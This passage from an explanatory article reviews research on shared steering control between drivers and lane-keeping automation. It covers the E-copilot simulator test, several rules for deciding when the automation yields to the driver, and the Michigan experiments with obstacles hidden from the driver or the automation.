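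The team then ran a test in SHERPA, a driving simulator at Valenciennes with a six-axis motion system (UPHF's *CoCoVeIA*). The driver shared the steering with the E-copilot through a first bend and then let it drive alone. Next, the driver had to take hold of the wheel and avoid three obstacles without switching the automation off. The team ran the test with the cooperative controller and with one designed from the vehicle model alone.

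To compare the two, Sentouh and colleagues multiplied the driver's torque, the motor's torque and the steering wheel's speed at each moment, then added up the products. They counted positive products as helpful interference and negative ones as harmful.

| | Without driver model | With driver model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative interference (N²m²·rad) | 20 | 9 |
| Positive interference (N²m²·rad) | 15 | about 13 |
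| Ratio of negative to positive | 1.3 | 0.7 |

(The 13 is calculated from the other two figures in its column.) Negative interference fell by more than half, and positive interference hardly changed. ANR also reports that the driver needed less effort to get around the obstacles, but it gives no peak torques.

One problem with the measure is that the sign of the printed formula depends on which way the wheel is turning. If driver and motor both push right and the wheel turns right, all three factors are negative, so their product is negative and the formula counts agreement as conflict. The formula works if it uses the absolute value of the wheel's speed. The researchers may well have calculated it that way, but they do not say so. If they used the formula as printed, the figures do not measure conflict.

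Correcting the sign does not fix the other problem. When the wheel is still, its speed is zero, so the product is also zero. The measure therefore misses conflict when the driver holds the wheel still, as in the hardest moment of the earlier example, keeping it straight beside the crate against 6 Nm.

### How many people drove

The controller appears to have been tested with only one driver, though none of the sources states the number of participants. Soualmi and colleagues write that they tested it "with a human driver", and the paper's predecessor, *A shared control driving assistance system*, uses the same words. ANR's phrase is "avec un conducteur" (with a driver). Sentouh and colleagues say that future experiments "must also involve a larger number of subjects".

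ANR's document lists two of ABV's planned reports as abandoned, one on experiments by LAMIH and Continental and the other on human interaction with the real prototype. The project did show shared driving on the Satory test track at its closing event. Testing with one driver was not unusual for this kind of work at the time. Another controller built around a driver model, described in *Shared steering control between a driver and an automation*, was also tested with one participant, in a simulator without motion.

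One driver steered round three obstacles with the automation on, and the opposing torque was apparently lower with the driver model than without it. A test with one driver can show that the design works at all, which is useful to an engineer deciding whether to continue.

This test had one driver, so it gives little evidence of how much other drivers would gain. In the Leeds experiment, one driver's timing varied a lot from trial to trial, so a difference between two runs by the same person could be partly luck. Practice could also have contributed, since Sentouh and colleagues do not say which controller came first. The driver also knew there would be obstacles and had been told to avoid them, so the test left out the step at which the Volvo drivers failed.

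Any controller that holds the lane more loosely will interfere less with the driver, so both controllers should keep the lane equally well before the driver model is credited with the improvement. Sentouh and colleagues report no lane-keeping figures alongside the interference scores. *A shared control driving assistance system* evaluated lane keeping and calls the approach effective. Soualmi and colleagues conclude that the cooperative E-copilot gives the driver more authority, "especially in hazardous situations". A direct test of that conclusion would measure how much torque a few dozen drivers, unaware of what is coming, need to move the car 3 m with each controller.

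### What the driver's torque can tell the controller

A torque sensor shows which way the driver is pushing the steering wheel and how hard, but not why. When the driver has decided to swerve, the controller needs little other information, and the torque signal arrives before the car's position changes.

If a drowsy driver's arm hangs on one side of the wheel with the weight of 1 kg, it produces a torque of 1.8 Nm. With the spring values used earlier, plain lane centring would let the car settle 0.9 m from the lane centre. A controller that adds an equal share of the driver's torque (*s* = 1) would let it settle 1.8 m away, which on most roads puts it over the line. Making a controller yield more readily to a swerve also makes it yield more readily to the weight of a resting arm.

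Some of the driver's torque on the wheel is unintentional. If the motor turns the wheel 10 degrees into a bend and the driver's relaxed arms stay where they were, they resist with about 1.7 Nm, based on the stiffness that Tanaka and colleagues measured. The sensor reading then resembles that of a driver deliberately steering against the bend.

Low torque is just as ambiguous. Drivers apply none when they are content with the car's path, when they are asleep, or when they see a crate and are waiting for the car to brake. *A psychophysiology-based driver model for the design of driving assistance systems* proposes detecting distraction by comparing a driver's steering with a driver model's. This method requires the driver to be steering, which may not be the case in SCOUT.

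ABV's driver monitoring provided a second source of information, but Nguyen and colleagues write that their earlier controller could not use it. Their later controller combines it with torque in a weighting function that sets how strongly the motor acts. The fixed driver model was another weak point. Oudainia, Sentouh and colleagues (2022), in *Online driver model parameter identification using the Lyapunov approach based shared control*, estimate the model's parameters while the car is moving, because these change with the driver and the situation.

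Drivers also need to know what the controller is doing, and Soualmi's thesis treats awareness of the current mode as a goal. SCOUT stays on during a firm swerve but switches off if the swerve is slightly firmer, and because the torque limit varies with the situation, drivers cannot learn by feel where it lies. The touch screen shows the current mode in green, but a driver who has just avoided an obstacle is unlikely to be looking at it. Drivers who wrongly believe that SCOUT is still on may let go of the wheel, leaving nobody steering the car.

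### If the driver does nothing

If the driver applies no torque, the E-copilot keeps the car in its lane and the car hits the crate, just as it would with plain lane centring. An impact at 50 km/h has less than a third of the energy of one at 90 km/h, but this reduction comes entirely from the speed limit.

A cooperative controller would not have helped the Volvo drivers who crashed without steering. It might have helped those who steered too late, because the same push on the wheel moves the car further when there is less resistance.

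## How the automation can decide when to yield

Soualmi and colleagues' E-copilot yields to torque on the steering wheel regardless of why the driver applies it. This is right when the driver is steering round a crate, but it also lets the car leave its lane when the torque comes from a sleeping driver's arm or from someone reaching for a bag on the back seat.

Drivers probably drift out of their lane far more often than they swerve around an obstacle the car has missed. A controller that treated every lane departure as drift would therefore usually be right, but it would resist the steering of drivers who were avoiding an obstacle. Researchers have proposed several rules for distinguishing the two cases, or for limiting the harm when the software gets it wrong.

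### A fixed share for each

The simplest rule ignores the driver's reasons and gives each party a fixed share of the steering. In *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*, Li and colleagues do this for a steer-by-wire car:

*u* = λ_D *u*_D + λ_A *u*_A

Here *u* is the steering angle the car follows, *u*_D is the angle of the driver's wheel, and *u*_A is the angle the automation computes for its own path. The weights λ_D and λ_A add up to 1. The system has to measure only *u*_D.

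The earlier 3 m swerve needs a peak angle of 7.6 degrees. If the automation asks for zero, the driver has to turn the wheel 15.2 degrees with λ_A at 0.5, and 38 degrees with λ_A at 0.8. But the automation steers back as soon as the car leaves the middle of the lane, so the driver needs more than that. With the automation's target angles from the earlier example, the driver would have to hold these angles:

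| Time into the swerve | Angle the car needs | λ_A = 0.3 | λ_A = 0.5 | λ_A = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 s | 7.6° left | 11.5° left | 16.8° left | 44.4° left |
| 1.5 s | 0° | 3.7° left | 8.6° left | 34.4° left |
| 2.25 s | 7.6° right | 4.2° right | 0.4° left | 24.4° left |
| 3 s | 0° | 7.4° left | 17.2° left | 68.8° left |

With λ_A at 0.8, the driver has to hold the wheel to the left even while the car steers right to straighten up. The largest angle comes at the end, when the car is driving straight past the crate.

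Li and colleagues simulated an undetected obstacle at 72 km/h. A larger λ_A made the car follow the driver's intended path less closely and made the driver steer more. One of their two model drivers had learned how the automation would respond and turned the wheel further to compensate, while the other steered as if alone and strayed further from the intended path. Li and colleagues consider the first model more realistic because people adapt to machines they use. That is plausible for lane keeping, which drivers practise every day, but someone who meets a missed obstacle once in several years has had no such practice and may behave more like the second model.

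In ordinary path following, the larger λ_A improved tracking and reduced the driver's effort, so no single weight suits both situations. A fixed weight also reduces a mistaken input by the same proportion as a correct one. With λ_A at 0.8, a sleeping driver who drags the wheel 10 degrees to the left changes the car's steering angle by only 2 degrees.

### Changing the shares when the driver steers unexpectedly

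Li and colleagues therefore let the software change the weights. It repeatedly calculates the angle that a driver following the automation's path would choose, subtracts this from the actual angle, and averages the difference over the past second. Small errors to either side cancel out, but a driver who is leaving the path keeps differing in one direction. If the average reaches 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), the driver's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and the automation's falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

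In the simulation, the software detected the driver's change of intention 1 second after it happened. If the driver in the crate example steered for that second exactly as in a manual car but had only a 30% share of control, the car would move about 0.18 m sideways instead of 0.59 m, even without any correction by the automation. A lower threshold would speed up detection but cause more false switches. Li and colleagues expect the best threshold to differ between drivers.

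The switch is also abrupt. A driver with a 30% share must hold the wheel at about 25 degrees to get 7.5 degrees of steering. When the share jumps to 70%, the same 25 degrees produces 17.5 degrees, enough for a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s² at 25 m/s. The model driver's steering input dropped immediately after the switch, which Li and colleagues list as a drawback. A human driver would take longer to react, and the car would swerve too sharply in the meantime.

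The rule responds to any steady difference from the predicted steering, including the pull of a sleeping driver's arm. In a bend, a sleeping driver may also differ steadily from the prediction by not steering at all. In either case, the rule could give 70% of the steering to a sleeping driver.

### Help that follows the driver's effort

Nguyen and colleagues use two measurements. One is the driver's torque *T*, as a fraction of the most the driver can produce. The other is a score *D* from a driver-monitoring system, which runs from 0 (distracted or tired) to 1 (fully attentive). They combine the two into a number for the driver's activity:

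*a* = 1 − exp(−(2*T*)³ *D*³)

A second formula, rearranged here, turns the activity into a weight:

μ = 0.25 + *z*⁴/(1 + *z*⁴), where *z* = (*a* − 0.5)/0.38

The motor applies the lane-keeping controller's torque multiplied by a weight, μ. The weight is 1.00 when driver activity is 0, falls to 0.25 at 0.5, then rises to 0.41 at 0.75 and 0.95 at 0.97. This U shape follows earlier research suggesting that drivers need most help when they have either too little or too much to do.

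For a fully attentive driver (*D* = 1), the formulas give these weights:

| Driver's torque, as a share of the maximum | Activity | Weight on the motor's torque |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 75% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rise at the bottom of the table makes sense in a sharp bend, where the driver and the motor push the same way. When the driver is steering round a crate that the car has not detected, the two push in opposite directions. Because the formula uses only the size of the driver's torque, pushing harder then makes the motor resist more.

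The torque opposing the driver could rise sharply as the driver pushes harder. Nguyen and colleagues limit their controller's torque to 15 Nm before weighting, and it tends to reach that limit in such manoeuvres. At the limit, a driver pushing at half strength would face about 4 Nm, while one pushing at three-quarters strength would face about 14 Nm. An alarmed driver could easily go from half to three-quarters strength. A designer could avoid this by letting the weight rise with effort only when the driver's and the controller's torques point the same way.

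In one of their simulations, a driver on a straight road tried to change lanes without telling the controller. For the first 5 seconds the monitoring score was 0, so the activity stayed at 0 however hard the driver pushed, and the motor prevented the lane change. The score then became 1, the weight dropped to 0.25, and the driver changed lanes without difficulty. They simulated the strong help at high effort separately, in a lane-tracking task where the driver and motor did not conflict.

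This rule resists a sleeping driver if the monitoring system detects the sleep, but it yields to an alert driver who is about to hit a car in the blind spot. It also depends heavily on an accurate score. A driver with a score of 0.5 would have to push at full strength to bring the weight down to 0.26. If the monitor counts a glance at the mirror as distraction, it could produce a low score just as the driver is checking whether the next lane is free.

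Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) object in *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* that adjusting the motor to the driver's activity is technically difficult because no available sensor measures that activity reliably enough.

### Measuring disagreement

The automation can also compare the direction of the driver's torque with that of the motor's. In *Human-Machine Shared Driving Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles Using Level of Cooperativeness*, Nguyen, Rath and colleagues (2021) multiply the two torques and add up the products over a short period, much as Sentouh and colleagues did to score interference. In the worked 3 m swerve, the driver and motor oppose each other throughout, so this index would fall from the beginning.

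The paper proposes reducing the motor's authority to a minimum when the index shows a conflict, but its printed formulas appear to do the opposite. They scale the index to between 0 and 1 and use it in place of the earlier design's monitoring score. If a conflict gives an index of 0, the activity is also 0 and the weight is about 1.0, its maximum. The software may scale the index in a way the formulas leave out, but an engineer who copied them as printed could build a motor that resists hardest during a conflict.

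Even with the formulas corrected, the index measures only whether the driver and the motor oppose each other, and an arm hanging from the wheel also opposes the motor. This design replaces the monitoring score with the index, so it loses the measurement that distinguished an attentive driver from a sleeping one.

*Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control* (2024) describes a controller that also infers the driver's intention from the car's movement. It uses how fast the car's distance from its path is changing to class the movement as drifting away, staying or returning. Fuzzy logic, which lets a movement belong partly to several classes, then sets the maximum torque for correcting the steering. If the system assesses the manoeuvre as unsafe, it raises its authority.

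The car's movement alone can mislead the automation about when to yield. *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control* mentions a controller whose authority depends on the time left before the car crosses the lane marking. A 1.8 m wide car centered in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. Half a second into the 3 m swerve, it would cross the marking in 1.5 seconds if it kept its sideways speed. A car drifting from the middle at 0.3 m/s would take 2.8 seconds. If the controller resists more as that time shrinks, it will resist the swerve more than the drift.

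### Resisting only a detected hazard

A car has a specific reason to resist a driver who steers towards an oncoming vehicle it has detected. Its reason for staying in its own lane is much weaker if it has merely detected nothing there, since it may have missed something.

Some designs rely at least partly on this difference. *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* describes a system that corrects an overtaking driver's steering to avoid oncoming vehicles, applying torque in proportion to the estimated risk. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) reviews a design that uses control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions for keeping a system out of unsafe states. Its automation intervenes only when the conditions for a lane change are at risk.

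Under such a rule, the driver could steer round the crate without resistance if the next lane were clear. If a car were alongside, the motor would resist, because the software would have detected the car but not the crate. The driver would then have to overpower the motor or brake to avoid hitting the crate.

The same rule lets a sleeping driver drift into an empty lane. The automation would step in only when the car came close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, assuming the software treats the edge as a hazard. That may be too late at motorway speed. A designer could keep ordinary lane centring for inattentive drivers and resist attentive ones only when the car detects a hazard, but the design would then depend on the monitoring system again.

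Marcano Sandoval (2022) proposes in *Shared Control Strategies for Automated Vehicles* that the automation supervise the driver, as in the eye-tracking design described earlier. His controller varies how strongly it acts on the wheel, and he developed it to support drivers who are distracted or overtaking.

### A motor that softens or stiffens

Izadi and Ghasemi, in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, leave the automation's target angle alone and change how firmly the motor holds it. The controller repeatedly chooses the motor's stiffness and damping to keep three quantities small over the next 0.1 seconds:

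- the gap between the steering angle and the driver's intended angle
- the gap between the steering angle and the automation's intended angle
- the torque between driver and automation, which measures their disagreement.

If the driver's arms are stiff, the weights on these are 0.2, 0 and 0.8, so the automation's own target has no weight, and the motor softens. If the arms are slack, the weights are 0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the motor stiffens to carry out the automation's plan.

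In the earlier example of two springs on one wheel, the driver and the automation aimed 8 degrees to opposite sides, and a tense driver turned the wheel only 1.2 degrees to the left. If the motor's stiffness drops from 20 to 2 Nm/rad, the same driver turns it 6.9 degrees to the left. If the driver's arms are relaxed and the motor's stiffness rises to 50 Nm/rad, the wheel settles 5.3 degrees to the right.

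Izadi and Ghasemi found the same pattern in simulations. With stiff arms, the wheel followed the driver's intention, but with slack arms it ended up closer to the automation's, and the opposing torques grew. The simulated arms had a stiffness of 1 or 0.1 Nm/rad, far below the 27 and 10 Nm/rad that Tanaka and colleagues measured in tense and relaxed people, so the simulations are weak evidence about real forces. The simulated driver and automation had also both detected the obstacle and differed only in which way they planned to go round it.

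The simulations also assume that the controller is given the driver's intended angle and arm stiffness. A torque sensor cannot provide both. If it reads 3 Nm while the wheel is straight, the driver may be tense and aiming for 6 degrees, or relaxed and aiming for 17. The rule would soften the motor in one case and stiffen it in the other.

Nakade and colleagues tried to estimate the driver's intended angle and stiffness from the sensors found in mass-produced cars. They tested the software on a bench where a motor stood in for the driver, so that they could check the estimates against the true values. When the software was given the true intended angle, its stiffness estimates oscillated around the correct value. When it had to estimate both, it underestimated the intended angle during steady input and therefore overestimated the stiffness, but it still detected changes in stiffness. *Effect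 of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control* instead measures the electrical activity of the driver's muscles directly and adapts the motor to it. This requires sensors on the skin, which few people would wear for everyday driving.

When a driver is asleep, their arms are slack, so the motor rightly takes over. If they wake with a start and grab the wheel, their arms stiffen and the motor softens just when they are most likely to steer the wrong way. A calm driver who spots the crate early and turns the wheel gently, with relaxed arms, could also meet a stiffer motor than one who panics.

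### Moving the planned path

Changing the motor's strength does not change its target, so the car still heads back towards the lane with the crate when the driver relaxes. A controller can avoid this only by changing its planned path.

*A New Scheme for Haptic Shared Lateral Control in Highway Driving* feeds the driver's steering torque into the path planner, which shifts the path towards the position the driver is aiming for. The related *Cooperative Trajectory Planning for Haptic Shared Control Between Driver and Automation* also uses the driver-monitoring system and a decision about which manoeuvre is under way. Its planner continuously adapts the path to the driver's actions and intentions.

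Suppose, as an invented example, that the planned path moves sideways toward the car at 0.5 m/s for every newton metre the driver applies, starting when the car draws level with the crate. At that moment the driver is holding the wheel against a pull of 6 Nm. If the driver keeps the car where it is, the pull falls to 2.2 Nm after 1 second and 0.8 Nm after 2 seconds, because the path has moved most of the way to the car. If the driver then lets go, the car stays clear of the crate.

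If the torque instead comes from a sleeping driver's arm pulling with 1.8 Nm, the path moves at 0.9 m/s, so it is 1.8 m off centre after 2 seconds and keeps moving. With an ordinary spring, the car would have settled 0.9 m off centre. Limiting the shift to 0.85 m, which keeps the car inside its lane, stops the path from moving further, but a driver beside the crate would then still have to hold 4.3 Nm. *A New Scheme for Haptic Shared Lateral Control in Highway Driving* describes helping the driver to swerve within the lane, where such a limit has little drawback.

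Nakade and colleagues add a test of persistence. Their planner adopts the driver's change of course only if it is large enough and lasts long enough, so a brief wobble does not change the planned path. Until then, the software adds the driver's steering to the automation's, as in the related design by Shoji and colleagues, so the driver can start to swerve immediately. Nakade and colleagues tested their design in a simulator and in a real car at 60 km/h, with a path down the middle of three lanes that the driver was free to leave. The weight of a driver's arm on the wheel can also pass the persistence test if it moves the car far enough.

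Changing lanes is a larger decision than shifting the path by half a metre, and some designs handle the two separately. *A hierarchical cooperative control architecture for automated driving systems* describes one layer of cooperation for controlling the car and another for choosing manoeuvres. In *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*, Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues use separate units to resolve disagreements about the manoeuvre, the path and the control of the car. They describe this as "more like a fast negotiation between human and automation" than a switch.

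With a separate manoeuvre layer, the software can check that the next lane is free before it accepts the driver's swerve as a lane change. A system that has missed a crate may still reliably detect a car alongside. If the lane is free, accepting the swerve does little harm even when the driver had no good reason to make it. For example, if the driver is asleep, the car ends up in the middle of another lane instead of against the barrier.

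But Altendorf and colleagues also write that the driver and the car cannot cooperate properly unless they perceive the situation in the same way. They don't when the car has missed an obstacle, so the software would have to treat the driver's steering as information about the road.

### Working out why the driver is steering

Torque on the wheel does not show why the driver is steering, so recent work tries to infer more about the driver from other signs. Wu and colleagues model the driver as switching at random between two hidden states, one in which driving feels easy and one in which it feels hard. Their software estimates the current state, and they design the controller to keep traffic stable even when the estimate is sometimes wrong. The controller adjusts speed during lane changes and does not steer. One version limits how much it intervenes, and in simulations based on recorded traffic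 it improved comfort but somewhat reduced stability and efficiency. The two states also do not show whether the driver is right to steer, since a driver swerving round a crate and a driver fighting sleep may both find the task hard.

*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a person and a robot arm share control. One model, trained on images and text, infers what the person is trying to do and how certain that inference is, and another generates the robot's movements. Earlier systems often gave the robot more authority whenever the estimate of the person's aim was confident, even if the robot was bad at the task, which the paper calls over-helping. This system also estimates the robot's competence by generating several possible movements, and gives the robot less authority if they scatter widely or are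 unstable. When 12 people used it to pick up, place and stack objects, it produced less disagreement between person and robot, weighted by the robot's authority, than the two other shared-control methods tested.

A car would also benefit from separating what the driver wants from how much it should trust its own plan. But the scatter test may fail when the car has missed an obstacle. If the planner works from a list of detected objects and the crate is not on it, every path it generates runs straight ahead, and because the paths agree, confidence is high. Software that plans directly from camera images might produce scattered paths when something odd lies in the lane, even without identifying it. Du and colleagues tested robot arms, so their experiment cannot show whether that would happen with a crate 100 m away.

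The driver's steering could also change how the software interprets its sensor data. In the earlier invented example, a car met 100,000 harmless objects, with an average score of 0, and 10 real obstacles, with an average score of 3. A score of 3 is 90 times more likely for a real obstacle than for a harmless object, but harmless objects are so common that an object with that score still has less than a 1% chance of being a real obstacle. Suppose an attentive driver then swerves away from it, and such a swerve is 1,000 times more likely for a real obstacle than for a harmless object. The chance rises to 90%, which gives the software good reason to abandon its path through that spot or to brake.

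The figure of 1,000 is made up, and it would be much lower for a driver who was looking at a phone. The method also needs some trace of the obstacle in the sensor data. In Philadelphia, the image that the Ford's camera saved contained such a trace, but the driver never steered, so the software would have had no steering input to combine with it.

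## Experiments in which the automation missed an obstacle

Researchers have tested several of the yielding rules only on simulated drivers. To find out whether sharing the wheel helps people avoid an obstacle that the car has missed, they have to hide obstacles from the automation and compare shared control with something else. Few have done so. One such study is *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020), from a University of Michigan group that included Gillespie, who had built the weak virtual spring with Griffiths. It put 11 people in a driving simulator and tested three ways of combining driver and automation.

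### Hiding two obstacles in ten

The simulated car held a constant 10 m/s (36 km/h) on a winding 850 m track, and neither the driver nor the software could brake. Ten cylinders, each 2 m across, stood on the centreline 40 to 50 m apart. Each cylinder appeared when the car was 40 m away, which left 4 seconds to avoid it. The earlier swerve formula gives a sideways acceleration of only 0.75 m/s² for moving 3 m sideways in that time, so the test was gentle.

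In each run, the researchers hid two of the ten cylinders from the driver by not drawing them. They hid two others from the automation by withholding their coordinates. The driver and the automation could both detect the remaining six.

The automation used model predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans a stretch of future driving and carries out only the start of each plan. Every 0.3 seconds it planned a path for the next 6 seconds, aiming to stay close to the centreline, steer little and keep outside a circle around each detected obstacle. A hidden cylinder had no circle, so the plan ran straight through it. The researchers started each plan from the car's actual position and steering angle to reduce conflict with a driver who had already begun to swerve, but the plan still led back to the centreline.

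The three schemes used this same planner:

| Scheme | Who steers normally | How control changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot (not Tesla's system) | Automation | The driver presses a button on the wheel to switch it off, and again to switch it on |
| Active Safety | Driver | The automation takes over when it expects the car to hit an obstacle it has detected |
| Haptic shared control | Both | The driver keeps both hands on the wheel and pushes harder or relaxes |

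Each person drove every scheme three times, plus three runs with no automation, in random order. That gave 66 missed obstacles per scheme.

### Three hits in 198

Drivers hit very few of the obstacles that the automation had missed:

| Obstacles hit | Autopilot | Active Safety | Haptic shared control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden from the automation | 1 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 2 of 66 |
| Hidden from the driver | 4 of 66 | 19 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
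| Visible to both | 5 of 198 | 3 of 198 | 1 of 198 |
| All | 10 of 330 | 22 of 330 | 6 of 330 |

Drivers steering without the automation hit all 66 cylinders they could not see and none of the 264 they could see. The automation steering without a driver hit all 6 cylinders it could not detect and none of the other 24.

The number of hits did not differ reliably between the schemes overall (F(2, 981) = 0.92, *p* = 0.40). F compares the differences between groups with the scatter within them, and *p* is the probability of an F at least that large if the groups did not really differ. The number of hits differed between the kinds of obstacle (F(2, 981) = 6.56, *p* = 0.001), and the effect of the scheme depended on the kind (F(4, 981) = 2.58, *p* = 0.036). Both results come from the 19 hits under Active Safety. When the researchers analyzed each kind separately, the scheme had a reliable effect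 only for obstacles hidden from the driver (F(2, 981) = 7.27, *p* = 0.0007).

Those 19 hits were the reverse of the crate problem, because the automation swerved for a reason the driver could not see and the driver held on to the wheel. Bhardwaj and colleagues observed that participants were often unwilling to let go, even though the motor acted more strongly in Active Safety than in the other two schemes.

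The missed obstacles show a clearer difference in how late and how widely people swerved. The researchers measured the car's distance from the centre of the obstacle when the car was first 1 m off the centreline. They also calculated its typical distance from the centreline during the swerve, using a root mean square, which gives large distances extra weight. Both measures exclude the obstacles that drivers hit.

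| Obstacles that the automation missed | Autopilot | Active Safety | Haptic shared control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance left when 1 m off the centreline | 8.3 m | 11.0 m | 9.7 m |
| Typical distance from the centreline | 3.15 m | 2.69 m | 2.87 m |

Drivers using Autopilot acted about a quarter of a second later than those using Active Safety (*p* < 0.0005). Drivers using shared control fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group. Autopilot drivers also swerved wider than drivers in both other schemes. The scheme significantly affected both the distance left (F(2, 915) = 7.34, *p* = 0.0008) and the width of the swerve (F = 6.73, *p* = 0.001). The paper also reports the swerve figures for another test, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

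According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, Autopilot drivers needed time to accept that the automation had failed and then to press the button. They suspect that these drivers thought the car had detected the obstacle and waited for it to act, as the Volvo drivers did. When the automation drove alone and had detected the cylinder, the car was 1 m off the centreline about 10 m before reaching it. So even in this gentle test, a driver who waited to see such a swerve had used up most of the 4 seconds.

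### Did shared control do best?

Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that haptic shared control "supported the best overall team performance". It had the fewest obstacle hits. Averaged over all obstacles, its swerves were narrower than with Active Safety (2.48 m against 2.74 m, *p* < 0.0005) or Autopilot (2.63 m, *p* = 0.049), and they began earlier than with Autopilot (11.3 m against 10.4 m, *p* = 0.047). Both differences from Autopilot were only just significant at the 0.05 level.

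The conclusion is much weaker for missed obstacles. There was one hit under Autopilot, none under Active Safety and two under shared control. If Active Safety and shared control were equally safe, two hits would both fall under the same scheme about half the time by chance. Rough 95% intervals for the hit rate are 0 to 5% for Active Safety, 0 to 8% for Autopilot and 0.4 to 11% for shared control. The true intervals are wider, because the same 11 people produced all the encounters.

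Cars hit 6 obstacles under shared control and 10 under Autopilot. The whole difference came from obstacles that both the driver and the automation could see, where shared control had 1 hit and Autopilot had 5. On the 132 obstacles that either the driver or the automation could not see, each scheme had 5 hits.

Drivers hit none of these obstacles under Active Safety because they were already steering, and the automation did nothing until it expected a collision. When it missed an obstacle, the scheme was the same as driving by hand, so drivers did not have to notice a failure or take over. Drivers steering by hand also hit no visible obstacles. Shared control was slightly worse than Active Safety on all three measures for these obstacles, but none of the differences was reliable.

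The ranking therefore depends on how often the driver and the automation each miss obstacles. Active Safety had 16 more hits than shared control on obstacles hidden only from the driver, and 2 fewer on those hidden only from the automation. It would produce fewer hits than shared control if the automation missed more than eight obstacles for each one the driver missed. That ratio could easily be far off because it rests on a difference of only two hits, but it shows how much the overall result depends on the researchers' decision to make both kinds of failure equally frequent.

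The failures were also frequent and expected. Bhardwaj and colleagues told the drivers beforehand that the screen would not show two of the ten obstacles and that the automation would miss another two, but did not say which. The automation missed an obstacle about every 45 seconds, whereas a driver using lane centring may go for months without this happening. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that people probably handle a rare fault quite differently from one that occurs at an expected rate of 20%.

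It is also unclear how hard the shared motor was to overpower, because the paper reports no steering torques. The paper says that the researchers chose the motor's strength so that drivers could easily override it, but its discussion suggests that the motor was too strong and gave the automation more control than the driver. The settings for shared control were identical to those for Autopilot. They included an integral term, which doubled the motor's command after half a second if the wheel stayed a constant angle away from the plan. The software reset the term only once the wheel had matched the plan for five readings in a row. A weaker motor might have done better on the missed obstacles and worse on the ones that drivers could not see.

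Drivers alone and the automation alone hit none of the obstacles that both could see, but together they hit 9 of 594 (1.5%). If drivers steering by hand also had a 1.5% chance of hitting each visible obstacle, they would have avoided all 264 they faced only about 2% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the added automation to a back-seat driver, but they did not formally compare shared control with the baseline runs, because those had a different mix of failures.

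### One second to react

A later Michigan experiment, *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020), tested automation that acts only in emergencies. The 48 drivers did not expect it to fail. They steered by hand at 60 km/h, and pedestrians, deer and vehicles came in from the right and stopped in the lane about a second ahead. The automation then swerved left around them.

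The researchers divided the drivers into three groups of 16. In one group, the system disconnected the steering wheel from the front wheels during the swerve, so the driver's steering had no effect. In the other two groups, the steering wheel stayed connected. One of these groups had a soft motor (5.96 Nm/rad) and the other had a stiff motor (18.46 Nm/rad, close to the 20 Nm/rad used in the worked swerve).

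The researchers told the drivers that the automation would always switch on and help, and it did so for the two training obstacles and the next eight. In the last run, it stayed idle for half of each group when an obstacle appeared, which is the silent failure of the crate example. For the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle.

| Collisions | Disconnected | Stiff motor | Soft motor |
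| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation works | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Automation stays idle | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Automation swerves into traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Outcomes were better when the automation was right and worse when it was wrong if it controlled the steering more strongly. The differences were significant when the automation worked (*p* = 0.009) and when it swerved into traffic (*p* = 0.006), but not when it stayed idle (*p* = 0.147). With eight people per group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect in the idle case.

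The idle figures also need care because the system never switched on, so its motor presumably added no torque and the wheel should have felt the same to the stiff and soft groups. If the difference between 4 and 2 collisions is real, it must come from what drivers learned to expect during the earlier swerves. Drivers in the disconnected group said they had relied on the automation, and they reacted very late or not at all.

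Half of the 24 drivers whose system did not react hit the obstacle, while drivers in the earlier experiment hit only 3 of the 198 obstacles that the automation had missed. The later drivers had one second to react instead of four and were going faster, which explains part of the difference. It probably also mattered that the earlier drivers had been warned that two obstacles in ten would go undetected, while the later drivers had been promised that none would.

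The 29 collisions with the soft motor show the drawback of automation that is easy to override. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute them to startled drivers who resisted a correct swerve. Drivers with the stiff motor sometimes overshot the edge of the road instead, perhaps because they resisted at first and gave way once they saw the obstacle. The researchers suggest a motor that is stiff when the software's confidence is high and soft when it is low. That would help with doubtful detections, but not with obstacles the software had not detected at all.

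### An accelerator pedal that stiffens

Drivers and automated cars can also share control through a pedal. In *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (Koerten, Abbink and Zgonnikov, 2022), 24 people drove in a simulator around a ring road with 20 other cars. Software calculated a speed that would smooth out the traffic jams that form without any obvious cause when drivers keep speeding up and slowing down. The researchers compared three ways of using that speed.

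Each person drove for 8 minutes with ordinary pedals, 8 minutes with a haptic accelerator and 8 minutes with the car working both pedals. The haptic accelerator became stiffer when the driver should ease off and slightly softer when the driver should speed up. The researchers did not add haptic feedback to the brake, because people in pilot tests felt unsafe when its resistance changed.

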